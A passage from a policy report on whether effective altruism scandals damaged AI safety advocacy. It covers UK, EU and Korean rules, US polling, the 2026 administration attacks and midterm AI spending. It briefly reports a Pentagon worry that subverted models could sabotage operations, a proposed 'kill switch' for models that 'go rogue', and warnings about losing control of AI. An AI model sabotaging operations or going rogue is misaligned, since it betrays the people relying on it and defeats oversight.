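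The business committee came much closer to the advocates' position. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British policy. They include the lack of:

- a legal right to examine models before release;
- independent checks on companies' safety claims;
- controls on models that companies use internally;
- compulsory incident reports;
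- a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

California's SB 1047 would have dealt with most of these, but Newsom vetoed it. Two years later, a committee with members from three parties was therefore recommending more than California had enacted. The committee could not make the government act, but its members obviously did not think the subject disreputable.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

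According to *Andy Burnham's AI Question* (Manthorpe), AI was not a priority for Andy Burnham when he was about to become prime minister in 2026. By 22 September, he was offering to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November, he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that humans must always keep control of it.

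Burnham proposed that G20 members agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

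In the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham attributed his intervention to the AI Security Institute, to conversations with AI companies and to other leaders. He read out parts of a letter the institute had sent him the day before, in which it warned that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also reports the institute's judgement that current safety methods have "significant limitations". Burnham credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute.

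Politicians like to present their decisions as expert advice, and Burnham had other reasons to act. AI agents had reportedly attacked government systems in three countries that autumn. He said British authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and one attack had apparently hit the welfare ministry. These incidents explain the timing better than anything advocates did. But he had an official body ready to advise him on what the incidents might mean, and advocates had helped persuade the government to create it in 2023.

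Eleven days before reports of Burnham's plan, ControlAI's letter asked him to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. The timing is only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence that the letter influenced him, since any prime minister looking for a forum would have noticed that Britain was about to chair the G20. Advocates also got less than they wanted. Burnham's principles do not include a ban on superintelligence or name anyone with the power to stop a release, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wanted an international agreement before any British law. That agreement may never be reached. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

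### Binding rules in Europe

The crisis at OpenAI does not seem to have discredited AI safety in Brussels. The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act when OpenAI's board fired Altman, and France, Germany and Italy wanted developers of general-purpose models to regulate themselves. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Reuters that the drama at OpenAI proved that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements. Three weeks after the firing, negotiators agreed on binding duties for the most capable models.

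The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test such models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

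A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter covers four main risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies that sign promise to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and not to proceed with a model that exceeds it. They must usually let outside experts evaluate the model too. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses has to show that it complies with the law in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

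Independent experts drafted the code after consulting about 1,000 companies, researchers and campaigners. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical measures against risk. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI was a vice-chair of the group on how companies should govern risk internally. The Commission appointed him in the autumn of 2024, within weeks of Cruz's letter about the centre. Cruz's suspicion of the centre did not keep Anderljung from helping to write European rules. He shared the drafting with many others, so his role is better evidence of access than of influence over the result.

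Europe later retreated on other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to 2028 for AI built into some products. Large European companies had asked for a delay. The Commission did not propose delaying the duties on the most capable models, which had applied since August 2025. As in Washington, the rules meant to prevent catastrophe survived better than those meant to prevent discrimination, which is evidence against stigma as the cause of the retreat.

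### A scientists' report and a summit in India

Bengio's International AI Safety Report reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm. More than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. The report's staff are based at the British institute. The report makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can support it more easily. The second edition came out in February 2026. According to Time, the United States declined to back it after backing the first.

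Two weeks later, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the successor to the Bletchley and Paris summits. More than 80 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration about wider access to AI, economic growth, skills, science and trustworthy systems. They made no commitments on catastrophe or loss of control. Leading companies also made voluntary promises, but these were to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

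EA's reputation is a poor explanation for this outcome. India wanted investment, cheaper computing power and models that work in its languages, and many of its guests wanted the same. They had reason to give those goals priority over a danger that rich countries had raised, whatever they thought of Bankman-Fried. The focus of the summits had already begun to shift in Paris a year earlier.

### South Korea's light law

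South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 with almost no opposition, three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The Act took effect in January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the systems' life and prepare to respond to accidents. The Act also covers "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring, and requires companies to label some AI-generated content.

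This success seems to fit the damage claim, because EA was obscure in South Korea, but legislators had combined the safety duties with extensive support for the Korean AI industry. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Korean developers had not announced any model close to the threshold, so the safety duties threatened few domestic interests. Advocates got a law sooner in South Korea than in California, but the maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is about 50 times higher.

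China does not fit the pattern either. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping's view that AI should always remain under human control, but it also quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who dismissed a warning by Dario Amodei as "fearmongering" and complained about confrontation and vicious competition, not effective altruism.

### Institutions, companies and American pressure

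| Place | Exposure to the EA controversy | What advocates gained | What was still missing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | High | Voluntary testing | A law on frontier models |
| Britain | Moderate | A large testing institute, the G20 proposal | A law on frontier models |
| European Union | Low | Binding duties and a detailed code | Approval before release |
| South Korea | Very low | Binding duties | Substantial fines |
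| India's summit | Very low | Little | Any promise about catastrophe |

AI safety advocates did best in the European Union, where EA was less controversial than in Washington. This fits the claim that reputational damage reduced their influence, but the other cases in the table fit it poorly. Advocates got little in India, where EA was obscure, and built their strongest government institution in Britain, where the press had attacked EA since 2023. They also failed to get a frontier AI law in Britain but won several in American states. Five cases cannot rule out a modest effect, but the failures abroad were so similar to the American ones that stigma is unlikely to be the main cause of either.

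Institutions explain more of the difference than reputation does. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before FTX collapsed, and the Commission, member states and Parliament must all take part in changing a European law once it is in force. Biden's reporting requirements depended on an executive order that his successor could cancel in a day. Britain's institute had no better legal protection, but a Conservative founded it and Labour prime ministers kept it, so neither party had reason to treat it as the other's project. Institutions are a weaker explanation for why Britain has not passed an AI bill. Labour's majority was large enough to pass one, so ministers must have decided that it was not worth doing.

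The absence of large AI companies probably helped AI safety in Brussels and Seoul, where foreign companies would bear most of the cost of strict frontier rules. It can't be the whole reason, since France and Germany tried to weaken the European rules partly to protect their own start-ups. In Britain, the shortage of such companies made a law harder to argue for. Google DeepMind is based in London, but most of the companies that a frontier law would cover are in the United States or China, so Narayan could argue that a domestic law would achieve little. Ministers also wanted those companies to invest in Britain.

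American pressure could have spread the stigma to London or Brussels if the Trump administration opposed AI safety because of effective altruism, but the pressure looks more like a defence of American companies and American control than a reaction to effective altruists. The administration objected to European digital regulation in general, including social media rules that EA had nothing to do with. Its request about the British testers concerned who would see American models first.

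## Did the public turn against AI regulation?

Polls show no sign that Americans turned against AI regulation after FTX collapsed or OpenAI's board fired Altman. Most adults feared in 2023 that AI rules would be too weak, and most wanted stricter rules in late 2026. Polls that repeat the same question for years are the most useful, because a small change in wording can alter the answers more than either scandal probably did.

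### Two long-running questions

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The figures below come from Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The latest survey, in June 2026, had 3,488 respondents (SSRS, 2026). Since 2023, Bentley University and Gallup have asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has the most recent results.

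| Year | Pew: more concerned than excited | Bentley-Gallup: more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 38% | Not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 51% | 31% |
| 2025 | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | 52% | 39% |

In December 2022, a month after FTX went bankrupt, Pew found that concern about AI was one point higher than the year before. It then jumped 14 points by the summer of 2023, most likely because of ChatGPT, and has hardly moved since. In August 2024, nine months after the OpenAI crisis, it was 51%.

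Concern about AI fell only in the Gallup series. The share of people who thought AI did more harm than good dropped nine points between 2023 and the spring of 2024, when 5,835 adults answered (Gallup, 2024). Most of the change came from people over 30. Younger adults, who are more likely to have heard of effective altruism, barely changed their minds. This is evidence against the idea that Altman's firing led the public to stop taking warnings about AI seriously, although the timing fits. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also improved gradually until 2025, which suggests that people were getting used to the technology. By 2026 the share who saw more harm than good had almost returned to its 2023 level.

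Neither question mentions regulation, and the polls that do are harder to compare. In August 2023, Pew found that 67% of respondents feared the government would not go far enough in regulating generative AI (Governing, 2023). *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that about six in ten of the 5,410 adults surveyed a year later worried more about too little regulation of AI than too much. The share was lower after the OpenAI crisis, but the difference may come from the wording, since the earlier question was about generative AI and the later one about AI in general.

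Later polls show no decline. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation in October 2026, six points more than in December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast. Pew had found almost the same share, 63%, in February.

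### Democrats and Republicans

Majorities in both parties have favoured regulation in every recent poll that reports results by party. The table shows results from Pew, an academic survey described in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, an Annenberg survey reported by ScienceBlog, and Navigator's poll.

| Poll | Respondents' view | Democrats | Republicans |
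|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | More worried about too little regulation than too much | 64% | 55% |
| Academic survey, 2025 | Support strict regulation | 66% | 54% |
| Annenberg, 2026 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Want more regulation | 74% | 61% |

Republicans did become less worried about AI itself. In June 2025, Pew found that 50% of them were more concerned than excited about it, down nine points from 2023 (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). Over the same period, the share of Democrats rose from 46% to 51%. A scandal could have reduced concern among Republicans alone, especially since the movement's main donor supported Democrats. But Trump had also returned to office and embraced the AI industry, which is a more obvious explanation for both changes.

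Changes in opinion about the government fit this explanation. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). People seem to have judged the government by which party controlled it.

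### Fear of extinction

Many Americans now believe that AI might destroy humanity, the claim advocates are most often mocked for. In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk of this. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a summary of the poll by Russia's state news agency, reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 46% saw a large or moderate risk, 15% saw a small risk and 7% saw none.

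The poll ran from 13 to 15 September, just after two Anthropic employees put the chance of AI destroying humanity within ten years at 10%. Some respondents may have been reacting to that week's news. Two weeks later, though, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, noted that people worried much more about humans using AI to hurt each other.

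YouGov has asked about this danger since 2023, so its results are better for judging change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026. Among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%.

Conservatives are the most likely to have heard effective altruists described as left-wing extremists, yet they were about as worried about AI as before. This suggests that the advocates' credibility with them didn't collapse. There may still have been some harm, since conservatives might have become more worried, as liberals did, if nobody they trusted had told them the fear was partisan. But liberals also had a separate reason to become more worried, because a president they opposed was promoting AI.

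### A scandal most voters missed

Few voters could have held FTX against AI safety, because few knew of effective altruism. In a Rethink Priorities survey in early 2025, only 12% of American adults said they had heard of it, and at most 2% could explain it. Awareness was probably even lower before November 2022, since Bankman-Fried's fraud brought the movement so much publicity.

If everyone in that 2% had supported AI regulation and FTX had turned them all against it, national support would have fallen by two points, which is less than the 2.9-point margin of error in the AP-NORC poll. If a quarter of the 12% who had only heard of the movement had changed sides, support would have fallen by three points. National polls might therefore miss nearly all the direct damage the scandals could have done.

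A scandal can also influence people who don't know what effective altruism is. A voter may become sceptical of AI safety after hearing a senator dismiss "doomers". If this had happened on a large scale, support for regulation should have fallen among people with no opinion of the movement, but the polls show no such fall.

Rethink Priorities also tested how people respond to the names and ideas in three pilot studies. In the clearest comparison, about 1,200 British adults read the names and descriptions of several causes and movements after the 2024 general election and rated each from 1 (dislike a great deal) to 7 (like a great deal). AI safety averaged 6.00, while longtermism averaged 4.75. Effective altruism scored about the same as "effective giving", which averaged 5.65. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism and 61% would rate it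 above effective giving, where 50% would mean no preference.

In a second study, the researchers divided about 2,100 American adults into three groups. One saw only names such as "effective altruism", another saw only descriptions, and the third saw both. People rated effective altruism lower by name than by description, mainly because more of them were neutral about the name alone. Most Americans seem to find the name puzzling rather than offensive. All three groups rated longtermism poorly, so people disliked the idea as well as the word.

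The third study, of about 1,400 Americans, varied the descriptions of eight causes. For AI, some respondents read about making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", and others read about preventing a threat that could cause human extinction. The more controversial descriptions were generally less popular, though the difference varied a lot. Advocates may therefore lose more public sympathy because of how they describe the danger than because of their links to effective altruism.

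Rethink Priorities warned against relying too heavily on these pilots. The British respondents also rated every item, which encourages people to compare the items and may exaggerate the differences. The pilots did not test how people react to an AI safety bill after learning who wrote it.

### Why popular rules may not pass

Congress had not passed a law on frontier models by December 2026, although two-thirds of the public wanted more regulation. One reason is that few people vote on the issue, so legislators lose little by ignoring it. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, an early 2026 presentation by a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters.

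AI had also risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year, so this protection for legislators was weakening. By November, voters in many towns were rejecting data centres at the ballot box. But neither party had much to gain from the issue nationally. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but he could withstand this because he never faced an election on that question alone.

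Many people who want "more regulation" may not want what AI safety advocates want. They may be thinking of jobs, privacy, fake videos or electricity bills. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up the *Terminator* films but said his main worry was self-driving trucks, a concern that politicians could address without requiring tests of frontier models.

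Poll answers also change with the wording of the question. When Blue Rose Research asked about AI's long-term impact on society, 18% of people were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. When it asked about the "future development" of AI, 44% were optimistic and 41% pessimistic.

Polls that mention a tradeoff should be more informative, but they disagree too. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, reported a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. Politico's poll used a more painful tradeoff, falling behind other countries, and the result was much closer, with 43% willing to accept that for safer systems and 37% willing to accept more risk to keep America ahead. Yet Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind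 China)*, found that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed wanted stricter rules despite a similar warning about China. Support for AI safety is probably broad, but much of it could weaken in a campaign that stressed the downsides.

Polls by advocates need extra care because many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads. Suppose 20% of respondents agree with anything and the other 80% split evenly. Then 60% will agree that the government should regulate AI more strictly, and 60% will also agree that it should not. An advocacy group that asks only the first question will find majority support for stricter regulation, even though opinion is evenly split.

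In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, made 1,007 likely voters choose between two positions, each with an argument attached, so that a tendency to agree with poll statements couldn't explain the result. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, but hardly anyone in Congress argues for no regulation at all. The institute's fuller *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) includes a more realistic test, in which required government review of the most capable models beat voluntary review, the policy Trump had just chosen, by 65% to 22%.

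In the same report, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when respondents could choose safety standards instead. The report also found that concern about AI was highest among the over-65s, whereas AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The two polls asked different questions, but their disagreement is a reason not to rely on either when deciding whom to persuade.

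The people who make and influence AI policy also see AI differently from the public. McClain and colleagues surveyed the general public and 1,013 AI experts, drawn from speakers and authors at AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. An official who takes advice mainly from experts will therefore hear a much more hopeful view of AI than most voters hold.

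Yet 56% of the experts also worried more about too little regulation than too much, almost the same share as among the public. They answered between August and October 2024, within a year of Altman's firing, and they work in the field where effective altruism is best known. If the scandals had discredited regulation among people familiar with the movement, one would expect to see it in this group. But there is no earlier survey for comparison, and these experts were conference speakers, not the investors and congressional aides whose opinions MacAskill and others worried about.

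Governments elsewhere have also moved away from what their citizens want. In April 2025, researchers surveyed 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States, AlgoSoc reports. In all six countries, people rejected the idea that companies should be free to develop AI without government restrictions. That same month, the European Commission published a plan that included simplifying its own AI law. But many survey respondents were ambivalent about what the rules should be, which left the details to companies and campaigners with firm opinions.

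## What did the 2026 attacks on effective altruism achieve?

If a bad reputation reduces AI safety advocates' influence, they should have lost the most in 2026, when the defence secretary and other senior officials attacked effective altruism (EA) by name and President Trump called its main fear a hoax. Yet that year the federal government began to control the release of frontier models, and groups that wanted stricter AI rules outspent their opponents in an election. Opponents have most reason to attack a movement that is winning, so the attacks may have been a response to the advocates' gains. Judging the attacks' effect therefore requires knowing what came before each one and what officials did afterwards.

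### Fear-mongering and the Pentagon

The attacks began as a quarrel with one company. In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published a talk calling AI "a real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was frightening people to get rules that would suit it, which he called "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". After Reid Hoffman, a large Democratic donor, defended Anthropic, Sacks accused the company of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

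Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a long statement about how often the company had worked with the administration. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 only after legislators exempted all but the largest developers. His tone was conciliatory, but Anthropic kept its policies. Sacks may have hoped to scare the company out of politics, but it later gave $40 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for AI rules.

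The Pentagon did more damage. It wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for "any lawful use", while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump announced that the government would cancel its contract with the company. On 5 March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which kept its products out of all defence contracts (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #69*). Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, explained that someone might subvert the models' loyalties and cause sabotage during an operation, a concern similar to one that AI safety researchers have. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

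Forlini reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, brought effective altruism into the quarrel by complaining of its "sanctimonious rhetoric" and saying it was being used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". But officials can use an insult to justify a decision they would have made anyway.

OpenAI offers a rough comparison. It amended its Pentagon agreement and said the new wording ruled out domestic surveillance, yet the Pentagon did not punish it. No other AI company, Chinese companies included, faced a sanction equivalent to Anthropic's. This suggests that officials objected to more than Anthropic's contract terms, and its association with EA may have been part of the reason. However, sceptics thought OpenAI's wording was vague enough to permit surveillance, so the two companies may not have been asking for the same thing. Anthropic had also annoyed the White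 House by supporting state AI laws.

The attacks mostly harmed Anthropic, though a former employee, Collin Burns, lost the top job at the federal testing centre weeks later. AI safety policy suffered more directly in Utah, where the White House had pressed Republican legislators to drop an AI safety bill, according to reports noted by the Center for AI Safety. Nothing in those reports concerns EA, and Trump had been trying to stop state AI laws since the previous year.

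### What Claude Mythos changed

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable change in the administration's position to that announcement. Until then, Bullock writes, officials had spent months dismissing the idea that AI threatened national security, and their main response to AI had been to try to override state laws.

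Trump's order of 2 June only asked companies to let the government review frontier models before release. Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, by using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology to foreigners. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. In October Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* called the result a licensing system in practice.

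Tracing the June 2026 decision step by step gives the advocates much less credit than comparing the outcome with their preferences. By that comparison alone, it would be one of their greatest victories, because licensing was their biggest unmet demand of 2023. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes how Amazon took its concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary. Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, to take this seriously. None of them came from the AI safety movement, and banks had reason to fear a model skilled at hacking even if they had never heard of existential risk.

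The timing also suggests that the model's abilities influenced the administration more than advocacy did. Advocates had warned about dangerous models for years without persuading this administration, which changed course within weeks of seeing one. The letter Humans First organised from Trump's allies came a month after the Mythos announcement, and Trump still rejected the mandatory tests it asked for.

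But the advocates had prepared much of what the government used. Since 2023 they had promoted testing models before release, and the federal centre that held technical meetings with companies that June was the renamed AI Safety Institute. Without their work, officials alarmed by Mythos would probably still have acted, but they would have had fewer people able to test it and no familiar proposal to adopt. Their only option might have been a cruder response, such as Lutnick's sudden order.

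Some of the advocates' strongest opponents were also leaving. Sacks had given up his daily role earlier in the year to join a presidential advisory council, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. Axios reported that another official, Ryan Baasch, was staying and carrying on their work. With fewer people in the White House arguing against controls, Bessent's worries would have met less resistance.

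Officials needed to talk to Anthropic, whatever they thought of its ideology. Wiles helped reopen communications even though the Pentagon had declared the company a risk in March. Similarly, in 2023 the release of ChatGPT made congressional offices eager for experts, and few seemed to mind the experts' ties to EA.

### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

The loudest attacks came in September, after new warnings from the industry. TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026) reports that Amodei called for a joint slowdown by companies, outside audits and international safeguards. OpenAI's Sam Altman also issued warnings. The calls to slow down threatened Trump's economic policy and the share prices that AI had lifted, so the White House had reason to respond regardless of who made them.

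On 14 September Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fear of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change, which he also rejects (RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026)). ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail. The Defense Department then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks revived his phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex".

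Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, had to explain to readers what effective altruism was and that FTX's founder had once been its standard-bearer. The officials Scribner quotes argued that effective altruists were dystopian and would make America fall behind China. They did not bring up FTX. Like Ted Cruz in 2024, they evidently thought other accusations would work better than the fraud, which was by then four years old. The scandals may have made the movement's name easier to use as an insult, but in September the officials attacked its beliefs.

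Forlini interprets the campaign as an attempt to discredit worries about AI before they led to legislation, and adds that public hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign started. The evidence for that growth is Politico's September poll on the risk of extinction. But the pollsters were interviewing people while Trump was posting, so the poll cannot show what effect his posts had. The polls taken later that month give no sign that he had calmed people down.

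### An accord two weeks later

On 29 September Trump signed an accord, which he called morally binding, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" to check them and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also quotes a line saying that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

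Two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump endorsed one of the measures Amodei had asked for. In October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it told companies to report incidents. By December it had agreed deadlines with the six companies. Each was to form a safety monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. One of the task force's vice chairs, Emil Michael, had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian.

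The accord can also be seen as a success for the attacks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies did not agree to slow down. The promises remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Trump may have offered self-policing to keep Congress from imposing something stronger.

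Events in the Senate give this theory some support. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. A month later, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), a reported bill from the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar appeared far from a deal. It was probably the same bill. Republican senators may well have hesitated to sponsor a bill to address something their president had just called a hoax.

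That would be a real loss of influence, but the label "effective altruism" may not have caused it. A president's opposition is enough to stall his party's bills. An election was also weeks away, and Democrats expected to get better terms after it. Not every Republican followed Trump's lead, either. In early October Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue".

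### Who spent what on the midterms

AI money entered a general election on a large scale for the first time in November 2026. Most of it passed through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Three networks did most of the spending:

- Leading the Future wants one light federal law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.
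- Public First wants binding rules for frontier developers. Its co-leader is Brad Carson, who co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, and Anthropic provided much of its money.
- Guardrails Alliance and its ally Tomorrow Together want to make the AI industry's money politically toxic. Gage classes them as populists, who object to the people controlling AI more than to the technology. Their backers include teachers' unions, technology workers and Democratic donors.

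Published spending totals vary widely because they measure different things. Rogelberg (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*) and Gage use the news site Transformer's count of spending declared to the election regulator. Stan (2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*) uses a different tracker.

| Source | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
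| Rogelberg, June | Over $50 million | Spending so far: $22 million by Leading the Future's side, nearly $28 million by groups wanting stricter rules |
| Campaign Legal Center, September | Over $180 million | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors on both sides |
| Stan, November | $79 million | Spending by AI super PACs on 68 seats in Congress |
| Gage, November | $72.3 million | Spending declared by 6 November: $27.9 million by Leading the Future's side, $44.4 million by its critics |

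The Campaign Legal Center's figure of $180 million is much larger because it counts what donors gave, not what groups spent on races. It includes gifts to nonprofits that do not name their donors, and some of the money was still unspent on election day. Leading the Future alone had more than $20 million left. The total also combines Anthropic's gifts with those of its opponents, so it is not the amount spent against AI safety.

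Gage's figures are a better guide to the balance between the sides, though they were incomplete. For example, Leading the Future's network had declared $3.2 million for its South Carolina candidate, while press reports put the sum at $4.8 million. The $48 million figure Axios published on 14 October must cover only part of the field, because Transformer had already counted more than $50 million by June.

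By Gage's count, supporters of stricter rules outspent Leading the Future by about 1.6 to 1. Some of that money came from the populists, whom this report does not count as AI safety advocates. Even so, the balance was very different from that in lobbying, where companies such as Meta had far outspent AI safety groups. Advocates had this much to spend because of donors who made their fortunes in AI, not because their reputation had improved, but the attacks on EA evidently did not scare those donors away.

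### The defeat of Alex Bores

Leading the Future tried to make an example of Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act. It spent about $8 million against him in the June primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan, and said openly that this was retaliation for his AI bill. Groups supporting him spent $18 million to $19 million. Politico attributes roughly $12 million of that to Public First, while Stan attributes about $15 million to it.

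Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. His defeat is poor evidence that voters disliked AI safety, because both men supported the RAISE Act. Lasher had co-sponsored it and promised to pursue the same AI policies, but told both camps that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". He was also the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had backed him with $10 million.

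Carson called it a "tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory" in Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Losing campaigns usually make such claims, and Adam Kovacevich of the trade association Chamber of Progress replied, "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." But an anonymous person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the group was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Dean Ball, who had written the fullest attack on SB 1047's EA ties and was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the group might have done better to support Bores. Lasher, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on data centres.

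Making an example of someone is meant to frighten other politicians. Leading the Future won the race but seems not to have frightened them, because its rivals showed they could spend more than twice as much to protect a legislator who wrote an AI safety law.

### A Democratic wave

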